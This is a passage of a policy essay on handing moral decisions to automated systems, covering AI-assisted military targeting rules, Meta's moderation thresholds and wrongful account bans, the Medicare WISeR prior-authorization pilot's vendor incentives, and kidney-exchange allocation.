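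Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems find as many valuable targets as they can but don't address whether hitting more of them sooner wins the war. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. This counts against treating the number of targets as a measure of success, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

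The other objection is that approving a target within seconds isn't a real review. The Pentagon says that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and its new doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, as Mail.ru's *Bloomberg* reports. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Washington Post that armies can now draw up target lists at machine speed, but that people still have to check them because AI makes mistakes. A quick final approval can be sound if other people have already examined the target carefully. If nobody has, the officer is likely to agree because of automation bias. An army could help settle the matter by publishing how often its officers reject proposals. If a tenth of the proposals are wrong and the officers reject almost none, the review isn't working.

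People also misidentify targets when no machine is involved. Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, admits this in the title of *We Shot the Wrong People*, but he still argues for human judgment.

### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and an official told Breaking Defense that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it.

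The directive makes an exception where speed is required. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets, meaning objects and not people. The exception is sensible, although the Tornado's crew died because a computer had misclassified their aircraft.

The directive requires little where chosen speed is concerned. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the target, are exempt from the senior review no matter how quickly that person decides. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover Maven if the Pentagon regards it as planning software, although the officers who order the strikes still have to obey the law of war.

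The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision might reduce testing and limit human judgment. No new text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide to the rules.

Compliance with the Pentagon's softer guidelines is patchy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements didn't match the guidelines, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines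 had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring after deployment is how an army would find out that its quick approvals were letting mistakes through.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026, and more than 100 states wanted a binding agreement, but decisions there need consensus. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian and the Associated Press, reports that Russia obstructed the talks and the United States also opposed binding rules. The delegates agreed only to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, and did not commit to making it binding.

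Even the treaty that campaigners want might not cover cases where armies choose their speed. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Lavender, as the Israeli officers describe it, would probably not meet that definition, because an officer approved each name, even if he took only 20 seconds.

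## Scale: removing posts and accounts on large platforms

A social media company can reduce the number of posts it has to judge only by limiting how much people post, whereas an army that wants more time for each target can attack fewer of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has rules against threats, spam, nudity and much else. Users of the two platforms produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If the total is 200 billion and a person needs ten seconds to judge each item, checking everything would take about 6 million hours a day, or about 750,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a day off.

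Checking removals is a much smaller task than screening every post, since Meta takes down less than 1% of what people post. In December 2024 it removed millions of items every day, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). If the number was five million, checking each one for 30 seconds would have taken about 5,200 people, and Meta already relies on thousands of reviewers. So scale explains why a machine has to do the screening, but it is a weaker explanation for any failure to have a person check what the machine removes. Cost is probably part of the motive for that.

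The largest public count of such decisions comes from the EU. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to file a "statement of reasons" when they restrict someone's content or account. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

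Much of that total concerns product listings rather than speech. A few marketplaces dominate it, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to an independent site that repackages the data and is also called *DSA Transparency Database*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counts 630 million statements for the eight largest social media platforms in the second half of 2025.

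The reported share of automated decisions is even less reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta described extensive automation in its separate transparency reports. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but claimed to have made them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The true share for social media is therefore probably higher than the share recorded in the database, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

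### From a score to a ban

Meta first uses a classifier, a model that predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule, such as the one on hate speech. A separate program then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer, as Meta's *How enforcement technology works* explains. The program may delete a post without human review when the system is nearly certain that it breaks a rule. Less certain cases go into a queue for reviewers, ranked by how fast the post is spreading, how harmful it could be and how likely it is to break the rules, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). Bullying cases often reach reviewers because the software can't distinguish a joking insult between friends from a serious one.

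A removed post can also count against the account. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, describes the system in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta may give an account a strike for a violation. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts that collect too many. For the worst violations, including child sexual exploitation, Meta disables the account after a single violation.

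The user can then appeal. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies, which users can turn to next, overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither figure measures the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal.

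### What the threshold trades

The score at which the program removes a post is its threshold. Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 posts, of which 3,000 are harmful and break the rules. With invented but plausible numbers, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Remove posts scoring at least | Posts removed | Wrongful removals | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | 2,020 |
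| 0.80 | 2,000 | 140 | 1,140 |
| 0.60 | 3,000 | 440 | 440 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes 880 more harmful posts and 120 more innocent ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Lowering it again to 0.60 removes another 700 harmful posts, but also another 300 innocent ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

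If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold also implies how bad each error is relative to the other. Let *H* be the harm of leaving a harmful post up, *W* the harm of a wrongful removal and *p* the probability that the post breaks the rules. Removing the post causes less expected harm than leaving it up when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*). A threshold of 0.9 is therefore right only if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as leaving a harmful post up, a judgment that whoever sets the threshold makes for millions of people.

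In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automated filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for users to report lesser violations. He also said the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

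The results look roughly like a move up the table. Spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta claimed about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States but didn't explain how it had calculated this. Removing half as much would halve the number of mistakes even if the system's judgment had not improved. Meta also said that violating content had remained largely unchanged for most types of violation, so the change may have done little harm outside of violent content and harassment.

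Meta has since begun to publish its precision, the share of removals that were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was still wrong. Precision doesn't account for the harmful posts that the system missed. Meta's EU reports for late 2025 put recall, the share of violating content that the system catches, at 52% for Facebook's automated moderation and 73% for Instagram's. The same reports give both systems an accuracy of 100% after rounding, which is possible because nearly all posts are harmless and a system that leaves them alone is right almost every time.

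### The child-safety bans

The trade-off is hardest for child sexual exploitation. Missing a real offender can do terrible harm, which is a reason to set a low threshold for banning accounts, but being falsely accused is far worse than losing a post about politics. In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation.

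One of them was a former teacher in London whom the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account and apologised at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him. Facebook also banned him for two days. A 21-year-old woman in Texas got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. Meta never told her which post had broken the rule, but she suspected a photo of herself and a friend in bikini tops.

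More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans of various kinds, and over 36,000 had signed a petition. By mid-2026 the petition had more than 65,000 signatures, according to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*. In June 2025 Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. It gave the BBC no count of wrongful bans.

A signature doesn't prove that a ban was wrong, and people who did break the rule have a reason to deny it. The restored accounts are better evidence, although a company might restore an account just because a journalist is asking. Users blame AI for the bans. They seem likely to be right given how Meta screens content, but Meta hasn't confirmed it, and in Ryan's case a person apparently made the same mistake.

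Appeals seem to have failed as well. A Chicago teacher told CBS News that Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes, which he took as proof that no person had read it (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). In July 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that wrongful bans were continuing and that appeals often led only to more AI. Europeans can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed in the vast majority of suspension cases.

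In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about an account ban, which drew more than 750 public comments, many from people who said they had never posted anything like child exploitation. The Board upheld the ban, which was for threats against a journalist, but called for detailed reasons, fair appeals and human review of borderline cases. It has no authority to hear users' appeals against account bans. The case also involved a failure to act on harmful posts, since Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

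Scale is a weak reason to leave these bans to a machine. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the work would take about 106,000 hours, or a year for about 53 people. If waiting is too dangerous, Meta could suspend the account at once and have someone examine it within a day or two. Ryan's case suggests the reviewer would need clear guidance as well as time.

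### What a random sample can miss

For most other decisions, Conitzer expects periodic review of a sample to limit the risk, provided organisations do it well. Meta estimates its precision with this kind of review, in which people label a sample of removed items as violating or not (Meta, *Precision*, 2025).

If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen decisions and a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 checks and 1% of decisions wrong, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

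The same sample is much less likely to reveal errors that fall on a small group. Say the classifier gets 20% of decisions wrong for posts in one minority language, which make up 0.5% of all cases, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. The overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.1%. The chance that 300 checks include an error drops to 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%, because on average only one or two of the 300 posts are in that language. If reviewers find an error, they will probably take it for an isolated slip. They would need about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

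Sampling within groups solves this with few checks. At a 20% error rate, 14 checks of posts in the affected language have a 96% chance of finding at least one error, since 1 − 0.8^14 ≈ 0.96. A platform could divide its 300 checks among 20 languages, 15 each, and weight the results by each language's share of posts to estimate the overall error rate.

Meta similarly measures precision separately for each type of violation. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), it does this because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Where a category has too few samples, however, Meta uses the figure for the next broader category, which can hide a small group's errors again. Measuring a group separately also requires someone to think of it beforehand. If the woman in Texas was right about the bikini photo, the group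 that mattered was adults who look young in swimwear, and probably nobody was sampling them separately.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the 14 checks succeed 77% of the time, and it takes 29 checks to get back to 95%. If reviewers always make the same mistake as the machine, more checks don't help. Meta concedes that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, and it may have two people label an item, with a third to settle disagreements. This catches a mistake made by one labeller but not one made by both. It can't reveal a bad rule either, because the labellers judge only whether a removal fits Meta's policy.

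Finding errors also doesn't repair them. At five million removals a day, a precision of 91% means 450,000 wrongful removals. Meta's sampling can estimate that number well, but it identifies only the few victims whose posts were in the sample. The others must appeal, or wait for Meta to find what their cases have in common. So Conitzer's claim holds only if the sample catches the errors, either because they are spread widely enough or because the platform samples the right groups, and the company then acts on what it finds.

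### When the same error repeats

Suppose a thousand moderators together make a million decisions a day, and each decision independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. They will make about 10,000 mistakes a day, almost always within a few hundred of that number. Now suppose one program makes all the decisions and has a 1% chance each day of a fault that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 10,000 mistakes a day, but the program makes none on most days and a million on about one day in a hundred. Real systems fall between these two cases, and human errors aren't fully independent, since moderators share guidelines and find the same cases hard.

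Repeated errors also weaken appeals. If a second moderator with the same 1% error rate independently rechecks the 10,000 wrongful removals, about 100 will stand. If the same model rechecks them with the same information, it will probably make the same decisions, and nearly all 10,000 will stand.

In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals for what the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". Engineers can correct a shared fault like this everywhere at once, as they can in a robotaxi fleet.

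When several firms use the same model, a person banned from one platform may be unable to switch to another. If two platforms judge independently and each bans 1% of innocent users, both will ban one innocent user in 10,000. If they use the same model, the same threshold and similar information about the user, the figure could approach one in 100. Something like this already happens within Meta. Facebook and Instagram share moderation guidelines, infrastructure and staff, and Ryan lost accounts on both.

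The Oversight Board also wants social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. That is reasonable for real threats, since a banned user can continue on another platform, as the man who threatened the journalist did. But if one company flags an innocent person by mistake, others could ban that person too, so a shared list would need a way to correct the error at every company that acted on it.

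## Cost: an AI check on Medicare treatments

In a pilot that began in six US states in January 2026, private companies use AI to check requests for treatment under Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans who are over 65 or disabled. The companies earn money when a refusal stands, whereas Meta gains nothing directly when it removes an innocent post. Each decision involves weighing a patient's claim to treatment against the interests of the taxpayers who would pay for it.

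Under "prior authorization", an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Private insurers routinely require it, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that traditional Medicare required it only for a short list of services, such as recurring ambulance rides.

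The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot runs until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose 13 services for the first year, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Each participating state has one vendor. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

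### From request to refusal

A doctor sends the vendor the patient's records, and the vendor's software helps compare them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows the software to approve a request but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse.

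Outsiders know little about how each vendor's software works. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes Cohere as saying that its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Even if that is true, the clinicians would mostly see requests that the software had not approved, and they would know this before opening the file.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to speak to one of the vendor's clinicians. A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Nobody can formally appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment, billed for it and had the claim denied, so somebody must first risk paying for a treatment such as a nerve stimulator.

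### The government's case

CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of American health spending. In a narrower estimate, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare found that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Even the higher figure is about 0.6% of the $1.03 trillion that Medicare as a whole spent in 2023. It is still a lot of money, and an unnecessary operation can injure the patient, so correctly refusing one may benefit the patient.

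*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on all the services selected for the pilot. Federal inspectors had warned of unusual billing and several cases of fraud.

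But most of this rise came from prices. The average payment per treatment went from $2,300 to $21,200, while the rate of use rose by 84%. Prior authorization can stop a treatment but doesn't directly affect its price. CMS dealt with the price separately by setting a national rate of about $127 per square centimetre from January 2026, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Spending on the other services grew by only 6.6% in five years, more slowly than the part of Medicare they belong to. About 86% of the people who received any of the selected services in 2024 were treated for orthopaedic pain, so the pilot mostly affects people in pain, while the strongest argument for it, the rise in spending on skin substitutes, concerns other patients.

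AI can add to the number of moral decisions made about patients, as well as take over existing ones, because it makes reviews cheaper. The usual argument from cost is that a machine does a job more cheaply than the people who do it now, as on Conitzer's imagined health hotline. In traditional Medicare, though, hardly anyone was reviewing treatment requests. CMS chose to check services that cost more than the review itself, and it cites an estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work. As reviews get cheaper, it becomes worthwhile to check cheaper treatments too.

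### What one more refusal earns

Reports give different figures for the vendors' share of the savings. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* repeats an allegation that it is up to 20%. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the rate at 25% for every service and state, before adjustments. CMS amended the payment method in December 2025, which may explain why lower figures still circulate.

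For each refusal that qualifies, the vendor receives

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient received the treatment, including other services billed with it. The discount *d* is meant to keep the vendor from earning money for savings that would have happened anyway, so it equals the share of claims that Medicare's regular contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary. The multiplier *q* depends on the vendor's quality score.

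KFF puts the average payment for a nerve stimulator at $17,200 nationally. With the 3% discount that CMS uses as an illustration, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average Medicare payment | $17,200 |
| After the 3% discount | $16,684 |
| Vendor's 25% share | $4,171 |
| The same share after a 10% cut for poor quality | $3,754 |

The vendor earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal, it must pay for some clinician time and any resubmissions. If these costs total $200 (an invented figure), refusing is profitable whenever the refusal has more than about a 5% chance of standing, because 0.05 × $4,171 ≈ $209. This calculation leaves out the effect on the quality score.

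The score does little to change this. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, indicate that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a vendor with a perfect score has 1,000 refusals that stand, all worth the same. If it adds 150 unjustified refusals that also stand, and its lower score cuts its payments by 10%, it is paid the equivalent of 1,150 × 0.9 = 1,035 refusals. It would lose money only if it added fewer than about 111. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a vendor from the pilot, but these penalties depend on CMS finding the problem and choosing to act.

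Vendors don't keep the money if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* also describes a limit of one payment per patient for a given service, which it says encourages vendors to decide correctly the first time. This is true to some extent, because repeated reviews cost the vendor money and earn it nothing more.

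However, the limit applies only within the 120 days. Under the guide, a later request counts as new, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second payment. If the vendor approves the later request, the rules for prior authorization seem to let it keep the first payment, even though Medicare then pays for the treatment and saves nothing. The vendor earns as much when a patient or doctor gives up for four months as when the patient never needed the treatment.

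### Evidence from the first year

The best evidence on the pilot's effect is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the Journal of the American Medical Association (October 2026). According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change elsewhere from the change in the pilot states, so a national fall in back injections wouldn't count as an effect of the pilot.

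Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other selected services fell by 19.5%. The researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need authorization, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it less likely that something else in those states caused the drop. Neprash said they can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", and billing data don't show whether a patient needed an injection. Some of the missing treatments may also have been delayed rather than cancelled, since the study covers only six months and many requests were held up.

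CMS expects a vendor to decide within three days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be complete in about two weeks. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to the EFF records. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who has regular injections for back pain, spent ten hours traveling for one injection because nobody told him before his first trip that he needed approval (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*).

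Refusals were also common. Two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, officials estimated that doctors won approval at the first attempt for only 62% of requests. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, since a vendor may refuse a request because of missing paperwork, and doctors were new to the system. Clinicians with no stake in the result would need to review the same files to determine that.

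CMS noticed some of the trouble quickly and, according to Hanson, sent letters to four of the six vendors between January and March. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's online portal missed an extended deadline. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. The CMS letters don't establish that any patient lost treatment they needed.

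Virtix later had to submit a corrective action plan. According to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), this was because it missed 72-hour deadlines, not because of the accuracy of its AI. Lateness is easy to detect because files are dated and waiting doctors complain, but a wrongful refusal is only detected if someone reads the patient's records and disagrees with the decision.

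### The software, the permission rule and the contract

None of this shows that AI reduced the number of treatments, because the research letter compares states where doctors had to ask permission with states where they didn't, and no group of states had the same rule with human reviewers alone. Prior authorization can reduce treatment without any AI, partly because some doctors decide that a request isn't worth the trouble. CMS reports that an earlier authorization programme helped cut Medicare's spending on five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections. Medicare spent $35 million on them in the last six months of 2023, 31% less than the $51 million it spent in the same months of 2019. That fall is larger than WISeR's, but it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison that spans the pandemic.

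Fewer treatments don't always mean worse care. An evaluation of Medicare's authorization programme for recurring ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. This is somewhat reassuring about prior authorization in general, but if a patient's only harm was being in pain for longer, it would probably not show up in hospital records.

Data from Ohio could partly test whether refusals caused a fall in treatments. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. If treatments in Ohio fell while Innovaccer was approving everything, refusals can't have been the cause, and paperwork and confusion would be the likely explanation. The published figures don't show whether this happened, because they are averages for all six states.

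The software's own effect probably shows up more in speed. In an earlier trial of an AI tool for hip and knee procedures, a Massachusetts insurer reported that it could process 88% of requests immediately. If WISeR's software worked that well, most patients would hardly notice it. The delays in 2026 came mainly from unfinished portals, missing letters and a hurried launch, problems that could have happened with any new system.

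The third change is that the vendors' pay depends on refusals, whereas Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. This gives vendors a reason to refuse treatments whether they use software or human reviewers, and a flat fee would remove it. CMS introduced the permission rule, the software and the new contract together in all six states, so their effects will be hard to separate, even in a careful evaluation. CMS could have made this easier by pairing the software with a flat fee in some states.

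### Who checks the refusals

As with scale, Conitzer expects periodic checks to limit the risk. WISeR goes further by requiring a clinician to look at every refusal, but the vendor pays that clinician. A 15-minute review at $200 an hour costs $50, which is small next to the $4,171 at stake for a stimulator, so a vendor can afford a proper review of expensive treatments. The greater danger is that a clinician who disagrees with the software costs the vendor the whole payment. There is no evidence that vendors have pressured their clinicians. But automation bias and the vendor's interest both favour agreeing with a proposed refusal, and critics quoted by TechTarget doubt that busy clinicians will resist the bias.

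The second check is the patient's doctor, who has a financial interest in getting treatment approved. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too much, as Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, which criticises the pilot. A doctor's resubmission therefore isn't neutral evidence that a refusal was wrong, but it does get the case a second look. Doctors can earn an exemption if vendors approve at least 90% of their requests over an assessment period, with a minimum of ten requests.

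CMS planned to collect figures on appeals and their outcomes but doesn't seem to have published any, so the number of refused patients who appeal is unknown. It is probably low, because patients can appeal only after having the treatment without knowing whether Medicare will pay. A low number could mean that the refusals were right or that patients couldn't risk having to pay for the treatment themselves, and the vendor gets paid in both cases.

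The remaining check is CMS, which audits whether decisions follow the coverage rules. But CMS also keeps at least 75% of the estimated savings on behalf of taxpayers, so it benefits financially from wrongful refusals, as the vendor does. Its conflict of interest is weaker than the vendor's because no official's pay depends on the savings, and the early letters show that CMS was willing to confront the companies. Still, the patient, who loses most from a wrongful refusal, has the least say in how it is checked.

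Conitzer's claim seems right here only if the checkers have no share in the savings. Outside clinicians could re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing what the software had recommended. The sample would have to include patients who gave up, since resubmissions and appeals won't reveal those cases. CMS could also pay vendors the same fee for an approval as for a refusal, so that the clinician's review would threaten the company's income less. But CMS would then lose the main attraction of the present contract, which is that it pays vendors nothing unless they save money.

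### Congress and the next services

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies. *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the office also classed WISeR as a rule that Congress can overturn. Democrats tried to overturn it in July, but the Senate voted 50–46 along party lines against taking up their resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

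Opposition to the pilot comes from both parties. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee voted on 9 June to bar federal money for WISeR or anything similar, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The spending bill containing the ban stalled, and the temporary law that Congress passed instead keeps the pilot running until 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. A resolution to overturn the pilot would still need the president's signature, so opponents may find it easier to attach a ban to a spending bill that the government needs.

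The pilot's harm is limited partly because its first services are not urgent, which leaves time for a doctor to object. But CMS may add services and states in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, and mentions services that would need authorization on a "more urgent or emergent basis".

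## Allocating kidneys and livers: complex optimisation and better prediction

A donor organ can go to only one person, so whoever allocates it also decides who goes without, whereas Medicare can pay for one patient's back injection without taking one away from anyone else. Kidney exchanges use computers because people can't search through all the possible swaps, a reason Conitzer lists as complex optimisation. The UK uses a computer to allocate livers because a statistical model can estimate how much each patient on a national list would gain from a particular liver. This is Conitzer's second reason, better world models.

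### How kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one, but the patient's body would reject it, for instance because the blood types don't match. The patient and donor can register as a pair and look for another pair to swap with, so that each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three or more pairs can also trade in a cycle, in which each patient gets a kidney from the previous pair's donor.

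Surgeons perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles, typically to between two and four pairs, according to Freedman and colleagues. A donor who isn't paired with a patient can start a chain by giving a kidney to a patient whose paired donor then gives one to another patient, and so on.

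A plan is any set of cycles and chains that uses each pair at most once. For every possible cycle or chain *c*, let *x_c* be 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and let *w_c* be its value. The exchange's problem is then to

maximise Σ *w_c* *x_c*, where for each pair the *x_c* of all the cycles and chains containing it add up to at most 1

If *w_c* is the number of transplants in *c*, the solution is the plan with the most transplants. Once the exchange allows cycles of three pairs, this problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. It is hard because choosing one cycle can rule out others. For example, a three-way cycle helps three people, but it may use up pairs that could have taken part in two separate swaps and helped four.

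### A tie between two patients

Freedman and colleagues use an example with three pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or with pair 3, but not with both. Either swap gives kidneys to patient 2 and one other patient, so the number of transplants can't determine whether that other patient should be patient 1 or patient 3. Without a further rule, the program still chooses between them based on technical details of the software, and so makes a moral decision that nobody has thought about.

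A committee could easily settle this tie. But 20 such groups of three pairs allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, plans, each with 40 transplants, and reviewing them at a minute per plan would take two years of working day and night. The committee could avoid this by settling the 20 ties one by one if the groups were separate. In a real pool, however, the possible swaps overlap, so choosing patient 1 may deprive a patient in another city of their only match.

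The shortlist that Conitzer argues against wouldn't help much. Suppose one in a hundred of the largest plans would satisfy the committee, and the program offers ten of the largest plans at random. The chance that the list includes at least one satisfactory plan is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%.

People can still make the moral choice, but they have to make it beforehand, as a rule the program can apply to any plan. Committees already do this by setting the weights *w_c*, though Freedman and colleagues describe the process as often opaque and ad hoc. When they wrote, the factors in the American national exchange included which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had previously donated an organ.

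### From a survey to a tie-breaker

Freedman and colleagues tried a more systematic way to set the weights. They first asked 100 people recruited online which patient characteristics should and should not count. Age was the most popular, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the survey had given it as an example. Health problems that people are thought to control, such as those caused by drinking, came second, and general health came third. Only 18 participants suggested counting whether the patient had dependents. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable criterion.

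Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Every participant saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results, to turn these 8,092 choices into scores. The model gives each patient *i* a score *p_i* such that the chance of a participant choosing *i* over *j* is *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*).

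| Age | Drinking | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

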